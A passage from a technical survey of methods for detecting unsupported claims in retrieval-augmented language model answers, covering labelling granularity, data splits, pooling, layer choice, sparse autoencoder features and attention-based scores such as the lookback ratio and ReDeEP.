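A label can apply to a whole response, a sentence or a single token. Rathmayr and colleagues converted RAGTruth's marked spans to one label per response, labelling a response "unsupported" if it contained any marked span. Such labels are easier to get right, since annotators agree more often on whether a response has an error than on where it is. They also suit a system that only has to decide whether to show an answer. But if a long response has one wrong number, nearly all of the text labelled "unsupported" is supported.

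Labelling each sentence separately trains the classifier to locate unsupported claims more precisely, so users can see which sentence to check. It also turns 1,852 responses into 7,799 training examples, though these carry less information than 7,799 separate responses would, because sentences from one response share a source, a topic and a writer.

Applying labels at a finer level than the annotators used creates new errors. *CORTEX* (2026), a study of token-level detection, used Ridder and Schilling's sentence labels and counted every token in an unsupported sentence as unsupported. In the ultrasound answer, this would label the harmless words "3D ultrasounds" as unsupported, along with the wrong range of weeks.

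A detector that scores sentences needs a rule for judging the whole response. Tan and colleagues flag a response if the classifier flags any of its sentences. This matches the definition of an unsupported response, but each additional sentence raises the chance of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags 10% of supported sentences and its errors are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of fully supported responses with five sentences, and 65% of those with ten. To keep the rate for five-sentence responses at 10%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 2% of supported sentences.

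In real responses, the classifier's errors are usually not independent. If an unusual topic or style raises its score for one sentence, it will probably raise the scores for the others too. The false alarms are then concentrated in fewer responses, so the share of clean responses flagged is lower than 41%, though normally still above 10%.

The figures in *InterpDetect* fit this pattern. The support vector machine had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.74 on validation sentences, compared with 0.64 and 0.90 on Qwen's whole responses. The sentence-level figures, combined with the numbers of supported and unsupported sentences, imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 15% of supported sentences. If each response had four sentences and errors were independent, 48% of clean responses would be flagged. Tan and colleagues suggest that recall is higher than precision because of false positives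 in the training labels, but flagging a response whenever any of its sentences is flagged would also raise recall and lower precision, even if every label were correct.

### Training examples with and without a source

Probes performed worse when Rathmayr and colleagues replaced RAGTruth's 15,090 labelled responses with much larger question-answering datasets. They trained these probes on 428,619 question-answer pairs, or 100,000 for the Llama observer. The observer saw no source, and they labelled each answer by how many words it shared with the reference answer. On RAGTruth's test responses, these probes had an AUROC of 0.642 to 0.723, compared with 0.879 to 0.894 for the probes trained on RAGTruth.

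Part of that gap comes from a difference in the classifiers' inputs. The probes trained on RAGTruth used hidden states compressed to 512 numbers, while the others used the full 2,048 to 5,120. When both used the full hidden states, RAGTruth's advantage shrank but remained for all four observers, ranging from 0.080 to 0.208.

Even then, the two sets of probes read different layers, and Rathmayr and colleagues loaded the observers with 4-bit weights for the question-answer data and 16-bit weights for RAGTruth. The training data also differed in whether a source was present, whether people had made the labels, and whether the labels measured support or correctness. The test responses came from RAGTruth, so only the RAGTruth probes were tested on the same tasks, generators and labelling rules they had trained on. The experiment can't separate the effect of having a source from the effects of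 these other differences.

For a specific use, labelled examples in the same format are more useful than a much larger number in another format, as Rathmayr and colleagues also conclude. A company that wants to check answers about its own manuals should probably label some of those answers before it collects a large general dataset. It may not need many, since Belikova and colleagues trained their classifiers on 1,000 examples or fewer.

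### Splitting by source document

Choosing test examples at random is often a mistake, because sentences from the same response can end up in both the training and test sets. Suppose a response has four sentences, and each independently has a 90% chance of going into training. If one ends up in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other three is in training is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%. Their hidden states reflect the same topic and style, so if most of the sentences are unsupported, a classifier with enough capacity can learn to recognise the response and guess the label without checking the claim against the source. The same can happen when one passage has several answers, or when one financial report has several questions.

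The remedy is to divide the source documents first, then put everything from each document on the same side of the split. RAGTruth's standard split keeps all responses to the same prompt together. Niu and colleagues randomly picked 150 prompts from each of the three tasks and put all six responses to each one in the test set.

*InterpDetect* apparently did not keep related examples together when splitting its data into training and validation sets. Tan and colleagues report a 90/10 split, balanced by label. They probably split the sentences at random, because each sentence has its own label. Neither the paper nor the instructions in the repository mention keeping the sentences of one response, or the questions about one report, in the same set. The validation scores may therefore be too high, and Tan and colleagues used them to choose the support vector machine over three other classifiers.

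Their final scores are safer because they come from a separate test file that began with 1,176 questions. All the sentences of one answer are therefore in the same file, but the same company's report, or even the same passage, could still appear in both files. O'Neill and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, and they do not mention keeping the two endings of a ContraTales story together. Splitting them could lower the scores rather than raise them, because the two endings have opposite labels and a classifier that recognised a story from training would tend to give its other ending the wrong label.

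## Turning hidden states into features

When Qwen2.5 3B reads a 200-token response, it produces 2,048 numbers for each token after each of its 36 layers, or about 15 million numbers. A simple classifier needs a much shorter list that is the same length for every response. Most detectors create this list by taking the tokens' hidden states from a single layer and combining them into one vector.

### From text to a single vector

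Rathmayr and colleagues use a simple procedure, and other studies differ from it mainly in the last two steps.

1. Join the texts in a fixed template: the retrieved passages, the question, the marker "Response:", and the response.
2. Split the prompt and the response into tokens separately, so that the position of the first response token is certain. A leading space keeps the first word of the response from splitting differently than it did in training.
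3. Run the observer once over the whole text and save its hidden states, without generating anything.
4. Pick one layer and keep only the hidden states of the response tokens.
5. Combine these into one vector, a step called pooling.

The fourth step drops the hidden states for the source and question. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so these states are the same whichever response follows and cannot show whether that response is supported.

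Rathmayr and colleagues shorten any input longer than 4,096 tokens by removing tokens from the end. No RAGTruth test input is that long, but with a longer source this rule would remove the response first and leave nothing to score. A system that handles long documents has to shorten the source instead, which may remove the passage that supports a claim.

### Last token, mean or maximum

Let *h*ₜ be the hidden state of response token *t* at the chosen layer, and let *T* be the number of response tokens. The three common ways to compute the pooled vector *v* are:

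Last token: *v* = *h*_T

Mean: *v* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*_T) / *T*

Maximum: *v*ₖ = the largest of *h*₁,ₖ, *h*₂,ₖ, …, *h*_T,ₖ, separately for each dimension *k*

Suppose a response has four tokens, each token's hidden state has three dimensions, and the third dimension reacts to a wrong number at token 3.

| | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
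| Token 2 | 0.4 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Token 4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Last token** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Mean** | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| **Maximum** | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The last token's hidden state doesn't show the error here, though in a real model it might, because attention can carry information forward from token 3. The mean keeps the error but dilutes it. In a 100-token response, the 3.0 would shrink to 0.03. The maximum stays at 3.0 regardless of response length, but it also keeps the largest random fluctuation in every other dimension. That fluctuation is larger in longer responses, so the maximum partly measures length.

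On RAGTruth, averaging the hidden states across tokens worked much better than using the hidden state of any single token. Rathmayr and colleagues compared the options by cross-validation on 5,000 training responses, so these AUROC values can be compared with one another but not with the test results.

| What the probe reads | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
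| Mean, best layer | 0.733 | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.785 |
| Mean, final layer | 0.668 | 0.700 | 0.736 | 0.732 |
| Second-last response token | 0.632 | 0.655 | 0.703 | 0.685 |
| Last token before the response | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.523 |

The mean beat the second-last token by 0.100 to 0.123 when each method used its own best layer, and by at least 0.070 in all 28 combinations of layer and observer.

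Hidden states from the token before the response score close to chance, as Rathmayr and colleagues expected, because the observer has not processed any of the response at that point. If anything, the score is too low, because the prompt identifies the task, and a classifier given only the task would score about 0.67 on RAGTruth as a whole. Data-to-text responses there contain far more errors than the others. Perhaps error rates were more even across tasks in the 5,000 responses used here.

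O'Neill and colleagues used only the activations at the final full stop, yet their F1 was 0.97 and 0.99 on the two sets of news summaries. That position is more informative in their task because the possible error is always in a short last sentence, so the full stop comes soon after it. A RAGTruth response can be much longer, with one wrong number near the beginning. Attention heads would have to carry information about that number across all the text in between for it to be detectable at the last token, and that information may not help the model predict the next token there.

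The exact position differs too. If a response ends with a full stop, its second-last token is usually part of the last word, so the observer has not yet processed the complete sentence. The type of error also matters. The invented details in the news summaries may be easy to spot, and a probe at the same position did far worse on ContraTales.

The choice of pooling seems to matter less for short answers. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors, including a version of SAPLMA that reads the last token at one layer and a probe that averages over the response at three layers. On the question-answering datasets HaluBench and TruthfulQA, the last-token probe had mean AUROCs of 0.879 and 0.706 over twelve models, while the averaging probe had 0.883 and 0.718. Part of that small lead may come from the averaging probe's extra layers. For long responses, the mean is the safer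 default, although nobody has yet tested it and the full-stop probe on the same responses.

### Which layer to read

Several studies have looked for the best layer in the same two models. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) used TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogues. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) used TruthfulQA, HaluEval's questions and FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia.

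| Study | Best layer in Llama 3.1 8B (of 32) | Best layer in Qwen2.5 7B (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Rathmayr and colleagues | about 16 | about 16 |
| Lee and colleagues | 12 to 14 | 18 |
| Aiersilan | 13 to 17 | 19 to 20 |

These results agree fairly well, given that the studies used different data and pooling. The best layer is near the middle in Llama and somewhat later in Qwen. For Rathmayr's four observers, the best layer was always at or just past the midpoint, and using the final layer instead lowered AUROC by 0.054 to 0.078. However, Rathmayr tested only seven layers per model, all in the upper half. For Llama, the best layer was the earliest one tested, so an even earlier one might do better.

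O'Neill and colleagues found a plateau across layers instead of a sharp peak. On one of the news sets, F1 with Gemma 2 9B reached 0.98 by layer 17 and stayed above 0.95 through layer 37. Hussain and Kantarcioglu fixed their layers in advance, at 60, 70, 80 and 85% of the model's depth. In Llama 3.3 70B, AUROC on HaluBench rose from 0.741 at 20% of the depth to 0.862 at 60% and 0.898 at 85%. They tested no layer beyond 85%, so their results don't show whether the last layers perform worse.

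Small, old models are an exception. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) probed eleven models for whether an answer given from memory was correct. In all three GPT-2 models, the probe worked best at the last layer listed. In the eight newer models, it worked best between 46 and 75% of the way up. One plausible reason is that a small model needs all of its layers to build the information, while a larger one finishes earlier and uses its last layers mainly to prepare the next token.

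The layer is part of the detector, so choosing it on the test set inflates the score. Suppose ten layers all have a true AUROC of 0.90, and a small test set gives each an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest of the ten measured scores will average about 0.95. Real layers get many of the same examples wrong, so the inflation is usually smaller. Aiersilan reported the layer with the highest test score for each dataset, with only about 80 test examples, so those scores are probably somewhat too high.

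Researchers can avoid this by setting the test documents aside first and comparing the layers by cross-validation on the rest. They then keep the layer with the highest average score, refit its probe on all the training documents, and evaluate it once on the test set. Rathmayr and colleagues chose their layers by cross-validation on the training data.

If a small dataset has no separate test set, each fold can serve as the test set in turn, with a second round of cross-validation inside the remaining folds to pick the layer. O'Neill and colleagues chose their layer on inner folds. Cho and colleagues found that this stricter procedure changed their results by 0.005 for Qwen2 7B and 0.026 for GPT-2 Large. Lee and colleagues found a difference of at most 0.010.

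With very few labels, it may be better to use the middle layer than to search for the best one. In Lee's experiments, always reading the middle layer gave an average AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.952 for the best layer and 0.918 for the last. Starting from the middle layer of a recent model lowers AUROC by about 0.01 and removes the risk of overfitting the choice of layer.

### Joining and subtracting layers

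If several layers carry the signal, using more than one might help. Lee and colleagues tested a conservative way to combine them, called LayerMix. It ranks the layers by cross-validation, trains a separate logistic regression on each of the best five, and averages the five probabilities. Its average AUROC was 0.954, compared with 0.952 for the single best layer. The main benefit is that users don't need to know the best layer in advance.

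The more obvious method is to concatenate the vectors from several layers and train one classifier on the result. When Lee and colleagues did this with an early, a middle and a late layer, AUROC fell to 0.870. The combined vector still contains everything in the middle layer, and a classifier could ignore the rest, so the drop probably comes mostly from fitting three times as many weights to the same examples. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had better results with three layers from the upper part of the model, using the averaging probe that slightly outperformed the last-token probe.

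Another idea is that the *change* between layers is more telling than the hidden states themselves. DRIFT, the detector that Hussain and Kantarcioglu designed, averages the hidden states over the response at four layers and then compares every pair of layers *a* and *b*, where *b* is the later one:

features for the pair = [ *v*_b − *v*_a , cosine(*v*_a, *v*_b) , length of (*v*_b − *v*_a) ]

Four layers form six pairs. Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers in each hidden state, so DRIFT produces 6 × (8,192 + 2) = 49,164 features.

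Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so the difference between two layers is the sum of what the blocks between them added. But subtraction gives a linear classifier almost nothing new, because a classifier that receives both layers can compute the difference itself by giving them opposite weights. The six difference vectors are also redundant, since the three between neighbouring layers determine the other three. Only the cosines and lengths, 12 of the 49,164 features, go beyond what a linear classifier could compute from the joined layers.

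The results fit this reasoning. Averaged over the twelve models, DRIFT scored 0.879 on HaluBench and 0.669 on TruthfulQA, while joining three of its four layers gave 0.883 and 0.718. Lee and colleagues also tested differences between neighbouring layers and got an AUROC of 0.810, far below the 0.952 from plain logistic regression on one layer. There is little reason to use layer differences with a linear classifier.

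Hussain and Kantarcioglu's results on RAGTruth do not help in choosing between these features, because both DRIFT (0.47) and SAPLMA (0.46) were at chance. These scores conflict sharply with Rathmayr's test scores of nearly 0.9. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 responses, but the small sample is probably not the whole explanation, because Belikova and colleagues scored above 0.8 on RAGTruth's questions with 1,000 training examples or fewer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also describe the model as "responding freely" on this dataset. If Llama 3.3 wrote new answers, RAGTruth's labels would not apply to them, which could explain the chance scores.

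### Sparse autoencoder features

A single dimension of a hidden state rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a weighted combination of directions from a large learned dictionary. For any one token, most of the weights are zero. The directions with nonzero weights often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a kind of name or a grammatical role.

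Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a detector called RAGLens on these features. For each feature, it takes the maximum over the response tokens. It then keeps the features that share the most information with the label, measured one at a time, and adds up a learned curve for each:

log-odds of an unsupported response = β₀ + *f*₁(*z*₁) + *f*₂(*z*₂) + …

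where *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are the maxima for the selected features. Since each feature contributes separately, a user can see which ones raised the score and at which words they were active.

Maximum pooling suits features that are usually zero. Suppose a feature is active on 1 token in 10,000 in supported responses and on 5 in 10,000 in unsupported ones. In a 200-token response, the feature has a 2% chance of being active at least once if the response is supported (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰) and a 9.5% chance if it is not (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰). Xiong and colleagues prove more generally that, while activations remain rare, the information in the maximum grows in proportion to the response's length and to the square of the difference between the two rates.

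Because these features are never negative, the mean, like the maximum, is above zero exactly when the feature was active somewhere. The proof therefore does not show that the maximum is better than the mean. The maximum's practical advantage is that it does not shrink in longer responses.

RAGLens had an AUROC of 0.841 on RAGTruth responses from Llama 2 7B and 0.896 on those from Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.746 and 0.824 for ReDeEP and 0.711 and 0.803 for SAPLMA. But RAGLens differs from SAPLMA in its pooling, feature selection and classifier, as well as its autoencoder, and any of these could explain the gain. Rathmayr's 14B observer probe had similar AUROCs (0.842 and 0.916) without an autoencoder, though it used a larger model and more training data.

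Dubanowska and colleagues compared the two kinds of feature more directly and found no consistent benefit. They used existing autoencoders for four middle layers of Llama 2 7B and trained classifiers on RAGTruth.

| RAGTruth task | Logistic regression on hidden states | Classifier on autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.690 | 0.711 |
| Data-to-text | 0.656 | 0.639 |
| Summarisation | 0.638 | 0.618 |
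| All tasks together | 0.795 | 0.711 |

The pooling method may have put the autoencoder at a disadvantage. Dubanowska and colleagues took either each feature's value at the last token or its maximum over both the prompt and the response. If a feature was strongly active somewhere in a long source passage, the maximum would hide its activation in the response. Xiong and colleagues took the maximum over the response alone. A fair test would keep the pooling and the classifier the same and change only the features.

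A team that wants accuracy has no good reason so far to add an autoencoder. It also limits the choice of observer, because each autoencoder works only with the model it was trained on. The better reason to use one is that it can help a person see why the detector flagged a response.

### How many dimensions carry the signal

A linear probe always reduces the hidden state to a position along one direction. Lee and colleagues asked how well the simplest possible direction works. They averaged the hidden states of the correct answers, averaged those of the hallucinated answers, and subtracted:

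δ = μ(hallucinated) − μ(correct)

The score for a new answer is its position along δ, so this "mean shift" only requires computing two averages. The tests used three models and three datasets, in which each question or dialogue came with both a correct and a hallucinated answer. The mean shift had an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.952 for logistic regression on the full hidden state. Adding four more dimensions to δ raised the mean shift's average to 0.891.

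δ leaves out dimensions that are useful only for correcting others. For example, one dimension might rise when a claim is unsupported but also vary with the topic, while a second varies only with the topic. The second has the same average in both groups, so δ gives it no weight. Logistic regression can subtract it from the first to cancel the effect of the topic. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method, makes this kind of correction by estimating how the dimensions vary together. A version designed for small samples scored 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap between δ and logistic regression.

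Lee and colleagues also removed δ from the hidden states, and detection fell to 0.499. They present this as direct evidence that the mean shift is necessary, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Without δ, the two groups of training examples have the same average in every direction, and the best logistic regression for such data gives every dimension a weight of zero. The score would therefore fall to chance however many dimensions carried the signal.

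Cho and colleagues measured the number of dimensions more directly. They used the labels to find the directions most closely related to correctness, then trained a probe on between 1 and 32 of them. Every model did best with 2 to 8 dimensions. GPT-2's AUROC, for example, was 0.76 with three dimensions and 0.62 with 32. Within the best subspace, replacing the trained probe with a rule that picks the class with the closer average changed AUROC by at most 0.02. With 25 labelled examples, this rule reached 0.69 on GPT-2, about 90% of its score with all the data.

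The dimensions beyond the first eight may still carry information, even though performance falls when they are added. With a fixed number of labels, each extra dimension makes it easier for the probe to fit noise, which can hide a weak signal. Lee's results support this reading. With 200 examples or fewer, a classifier restricted to three dimensions beat logistic regression on the full hidden state. With 500 or more, the full hidden state did better, provided that strong regularization kept the weights small.

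Neither study shows that the signal is equally simple in natural responses checked against a source. Cho and colleagues studied claims made from memory. Lee and colleagues used pairs in which the datasets supplied both answers, and a direction learned from such pairs may not apply to text that a model writes freely. They tested this with Qwen2.5 7B on 817 TruthfulQA examples. Detection scored 0.943 on the pairs, but the δ learned from them scored 0.477, about chance, on answers the model wrote itself. The mean shifts in the two kinds of data were nearly perpendicular.

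A low-dimensional signal can also be hard to find without labels. In Lee's data, δ accounted for less than 3% of the total variation in the hidden states. Rathmayr and colleagues use principal components to limit overfitting. These are the directions of greatest variation, so the first few could easily miss δ. That may be one reason their probes keep 512 components rather than just a few.

### Keeping the numerical precision the same

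People often load a model with its weights rounded to fewer bits to save memory. Rounding shifts the hidden states slightly, so a probe fitted to the old values may give wrong scores, and the program gives no error message. During development, Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally trained a probe at one precision and ran it at another, which lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. The upper end of that range is larger than the advantage of using the mean instead of a single token.

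A probe can work well on a model with low-precision weights if it was trained at that precision. Aiersilan loaded three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with 4-bit weights for both training and testing, and linear probes scored between 0.904 and 1.000. The answers came in ready-made pairs, so these scores are weak evidence of how well probes work on natural responses. Severe rounding can also produce invalid values. Hussain and Kantarcioglu got them at four layers of Qwen3 32B on TruthfulQA in 4-bit form and had to extract the hidden states again in 8-bit form.

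When Rathmayr extracted the hidden states again on different hardware, a rented A100, the probe's scores matched the original ones almost perfectly. The saved detector should include the numerical precision along with the template, layer and pooling rule. Storing the scores of a few dozen responses and recomputing them after every software update would catch most mismatches.

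## Turning attention and feed-forward activity into features

Some detectors replace raw hidden states with measurements whose meaning researchers chose in advance, such as how much a head attends to the source. The classifier learns from a table with one column per measurement and one row per response or sentence. Much of this work builds on three measurements from 2024: the lookback ratio, the external context score and the parametric knowledge score.

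### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, started from the hypothesis that a model makes more unsupported claims when it attends to its own recent text instead of the source. Suppose the source has *N* tokens and the model has written *t* − 1 tokens of its response. For one head, the lookback ratio compares two averages:

*A*(source) = total attention to the source / *N*

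*A*(response) = total attention to the response so far / (*t* − 1)

lookback ratio = *A*(source) / (*A*(source) + *A*(response))

If a head gives 0.8 of its attention to a 400-token source and 0.2 to the 20 response tokens written so far, the average attention per token is 0.002 for the source and 0.010 for the response. The ratio is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.010) = 0.17. It is low even though most of the attention goes to the source, because the average response token gets five times as much as the average source token. A head that spread its attention evenly over all 420 tokens would have a ratio of 0.5.

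The ratio therefore depends on length. With the same 0.8 and 0.2, it rises to 0.5 when the response reaches 100 tokens, and it falls to 0.02 if the source has 4,000 tokens instead of 400. Belikova and colleagues use the same name for a different formula, which divides the attention to the source by the head's total attention and gives 0.8 in all three cases. Their version also depends on length, but differently, because a head that spreads its attention evenly gives a larger share to a longer source. A classifier fitted to one version will not work on the other.

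The first response token has no earlier response tokens to attend to, so *LEMON* (2026) sets *A*(response) to zero there, which makes the ratio 1. The weights in Chuang's formula come from the position before the token in question, where the model predicts that token. In the ultrasound answer, the weights for "32" come from the preceding "and", so they would be the same if the next word were "30". An observer processes finished text, so it can also use the weights at "32" itself. This choice has little effect on an average over a long response, but it could matter for a single wrong number.

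Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, so each token gets 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues averaged these ratios over a span of text and trained a logistic regression on the averages, using news summaries and answers that the model wrote and GPT-4o labeled. On spans with known boundaries, the ratio classifier's AUROC was 0.912 for answers and 0.888 for summaries, compared with 0.914 and 0.833 for a classifier using the hidden state at layer 28. On eight-token pieces, hidden states did better (0.973 and 0.952, against 0.871 and 0.853), but the ratios did better when the task changed.

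The original hypothesis holds for only some heads. For others, more attention to the response went with supported text. Chuang and colleagues suggest that these heads keep the response consistent with itself. When the classifier was trained on answers and tested on summaries, the 100 heads with the largest weights by magnitude reached 0.828, close to the 0.853 for all heads. The 100 heads with the most positive weights reached 0.754, and the 100 with the most negative weights reached 0.744.

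### The external context score

A model can attend to the right passage and still get the claim wrong. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) examined responses in which Llama 2 7B had made unsupported claims. They identified the passage that received the most attention while the model wrote each error, and asked GPT-4o whether that passage revealed the conflict. It did in 77.5% of cases. This check suits contradictions better than baseless additions, for which there may be no relevant passage, but the result still suggests that attention weights alone would miss many errors.

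The external context score (ECS) therefore also measures whether the response resembles the text that the head attended to. For one head and one response token:

1. Take the 10% of source tokens that receive the most attention.
2. Average their hidden states at the final layer to get a vector *e*.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between *e* and the response token's own final hidden state *x*:

ECS = (*e* · *x*) / (|*e*| |*x*|)

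Suppose the head attends most to two source tokens with hidden states (2, 0) and (1, 1), so their mean, *e*, is (1.5, 0.5). If the response token's state is (1, 1), the score is 2 / (1.58 × 1.41) = 0.89. If it is (0, 2), the score is 1 / (1.58 × 2) = 0.32. The score for a whole response is the average over its tokens.

Sun and colleagues also define a version that works on chunks of text and needs less computation. It divides the source and the response into chunks and uses the attention head only to find the source chunk that gets the most attention from each response chunk. A separate embedding model then turns both chunks into vectors, and the score is their cosine similarity.

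That could be a weakness for errors like the one in the ultrasound answer. The sentence about weeks 20 to 32 and the one about weeks 24 to 30 are both about the timing of 3D ultrasounds, and so is the response. An embedding model would probably give a high similarity whichever sentence a head selects.

### The parametric knowledge score

The parametric knowledge score (PKS) measures how far a feed-forward block changes the model's next-token prediction. It relies on the projection that produces a provisional prediction from an intermediate layer, often called the "logit lens". For each token and layer, the calculation has three steps:

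1. Take the residual stream just before the feed-forward block and just after it.
2. Apply the projection to each vector. This gives two probability distributions over the vocabulary, *p* before the block and *q* after it.
3. Measure the distance between *p* and *q* with the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

The divergence compares each distribution with their average, *m* = (*p* + *q*) / 2:

PKS = ½ Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ)

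The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, when they have no token in common. Suppose only three tokens can follow "between weeks 20 and".

| Next token | Before the block (*p*) | After the block (*q*) | Average (*m*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 24 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first sum is 0.6 ln 1.5 + 0.3 ln 0.6 = 0.090, and the second is 0.2 ln 0.5 + 0.7 ln 1.4 = 0.097. The PKS is their average, 0.093.

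Sun and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the model is relying on memory. But the formula is symmetric, so a block that moved the prediction from "32" to "30" would get the same score as one that moved it from "30" to "32". A block could also get a high score by processing information that attention had just brought from the source. The score measures how much the prediction moved, and the reason implied by its name is an interpretation.

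### How ReDeEP combines the two scores

ReDeEP adds up the knowledge scores from selected layers and subtracts the context scores from selected heads:

score = α × (sum of PKS over selected layers) − β × (sum of ECS over selected heads)

Sun and colleagues select "copying heads", whose weights tend to make the model repeat the tokens they attend to. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads had a higher average ECS on supported responses than on unsupported ones. The difference tended to be larger in heads that copied more (correlation 0.41). A head's copying tendency also correlated with how well its ECS tracked the label (0.46). Both correlations are moderate and explain at most about a fifth of the variation between heads. PKS in the later layers was higher on unsupported responses.

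On RAGTruth, ECS alone beat PKS alone for all three Llama models, in both the token and chunk versions. For Llama 2 7B with chunks, ECS had an AUROC of 0.710 and PKS 0.618, and combining them gave 0.746. On a second dataset, PKS alone did better than ECS alone in three of the six comparisons. The selected heads and layers also varied a lot. On RAGTruth, the chunk version for Llama 2 7B used three heads and four layers, while the token version for Llama 3 8B used 30 of the model's 32 layers, which are hard to describe as a specialised store of knowledge.

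Two later papers question whether ECS and PKS measure what their names suggest. In *LUMINA*, Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) point out that Sun and colleagues linked the scores to errors but never checked that they reflect the use of context or knowledge. Yeh and colleagues measure context use by replacing the documents with random ones and seeing how much the next-token probabilities change. They then tested predictions that should hold if the measure is valid, for instance that it is higher for answers written with documents than without. All the predictions held in four models. This is only modest support, because each test used more than 65,000 tokens, enough to make even a tiny difference statistically significant.

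The second challenge is a result in the opposite direction. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) studied citations in long reports written by two Llama 3 models. It measured the length of the vector that each feed-forward block adds to the residual stream, because Dassen and colleagues consider the projection to the vocabulary unreliable. These vectors were longer for correct citations than for false ones. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the longer vectors reflect knowledge stored in the model that confirms the source. The result does not refute ReDeEP, because the measure, task and token (the citation number) all differ, but it does mean that strong feed-forward activity is not a general sign of error.

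A classifier can learn the direction of each effect from labels, so it doesn't need either theory to be right. But PKS may be a weaker feature in an observer than in the generator. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* tested ReDeEP on the TRIVIA+ benchmark and suggests that PKS values from a 13B Llama are less informative for text that other models wrote.

### InterpDetect's table of 476 features

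For *InterpDetect*, Tan and colleagues applied the chunk versions of both scores to Qwen3-0.6b and built a table with one row per response sentence. The model has 28 layers with 16 heads each, so each row has 448 context scores, one per head, and 28 knowledge scores, one per layer, for a total of 476 features. They standardised the columns, dropped constant and duplicate ones, and reduced each group of columns with correlations above 0.9, which left 341 features.

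Many columns were bound to overlap because a head affects its context score only through the chunk it chooses. In one example from Tan and colleagues, the prompt has five chunks, so the 448 context scores for a response sentence can take at most five different values.

Some of these chunks are not part of the source. Judging by their character positions, the first chunk in the example is the instruction to the model and the second is the word "Context:". Heads often give a large share of their attention to the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink. Suppose a head gives half of its attention to that token and half to a 500-token chunk of the financial report. If the instruction has 25 tokens, its average weight per token is 0.02, while the report chunk's is 0.001. A rule that averages attention within each chunk, as ReDeEP's does, would select the instruction. The head's score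 would then measure how similar the response is to the instruction, which has no bearing on whether the source supports the response. Dassen and colleagues make a similar objection to ReDeEP's own context score.

The correlations with the label were still in the expected directions. For every head, a higher ECS went with fewer unsupported sentences, and PKS in the later layers was higher for unsupported sentences. The agreement among heads is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because their scores all come from the same few similarity values.

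Tan and colleagues did not find the link with copying heads that ReDeEP reported. Their measure of copying took less compute than ReDeEP's, and they used a much smaller model from another family and financial text, any of which could explain the difference. They sensibly kept the scores from every head and let feature selection remove the redundant ones. A team using a new observer should not assume that it has counterparts to the heads that worked in Llama 2.

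### Singh's eighteen signals

Singh and colleagues computed a much wider range of measurements, which they call signals. Some are a single number, while others have a value for every layer or every head. The table groups them by what they measure and gives the number of columns for Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers with 28 heads each.

| What the signals measure | Signals | Columns |
|---|---|---|
| Residual norms: the length of the residual stream at each layer, its average over seven layers and its slope across all layers | 1, 11, 15 | 30 |
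| Attention to the source: one value per head, and an average over seven layers | 2, 12 | 785 |
| Attention entropy: how widely each head spreads its attention, and a ratio of source attention to entropy | 3, 14 | 785 |
| Feed-forward norms: the length of each block's output, and three combinations with source attention | 4, 7 | 31 |
| Early predictions: provisional predictions at four depths, their slope over the last eight layers, and how improbable the text is to the model | 5, 6, 13 | 6 |
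| Per-token grounding: the minimum, variance and slope of source attention across the answer | 16, 17, 18 | 3 |
| Measurements from outside the observer: the HHEM detector's score, relative length and shared words | 8, 9, 10 | 3 |

A model with *L* layers and *H* heads per layer gives 2*L*(1 + *H*) + 19 columns, or 1,643 for Qwen2.5 7B. Singh and colleagues list 1,647, and their totals for five of the other observers are also four higher than the formula gives.

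Per-token signals show drops in source attention that an average can hide. If source attention is 0.5 at nineteen tokens and 0.02 at the twentieth, the average is still 0.48, but the minimum is 0.02. The twentieth token might be an invented name or number, or it might be a comma, since the model may not need the source to produce punctuation.

Singh's system uses HHEM's score as well as activations, and that score already estimates whether the source supports the answer. Measuring how much the activations contribute would require comparing the system with and without HHEM.

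Singh and colleagues also used the RAGTruth labels to weight the heads by how well they separate supported from unsupported responses. This weighted sum beat the plain average of source attention by 0.43 to 0.52 in AUROC. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a gain of 0.52 means the plain average scored at most 0.48, which is below the chance level of 0.5. Part of the gain must therefore come from reversing the score's direction, since flipping a score's sign turns an AUROC of 0.30 into 0.70.

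### Where the signal lies

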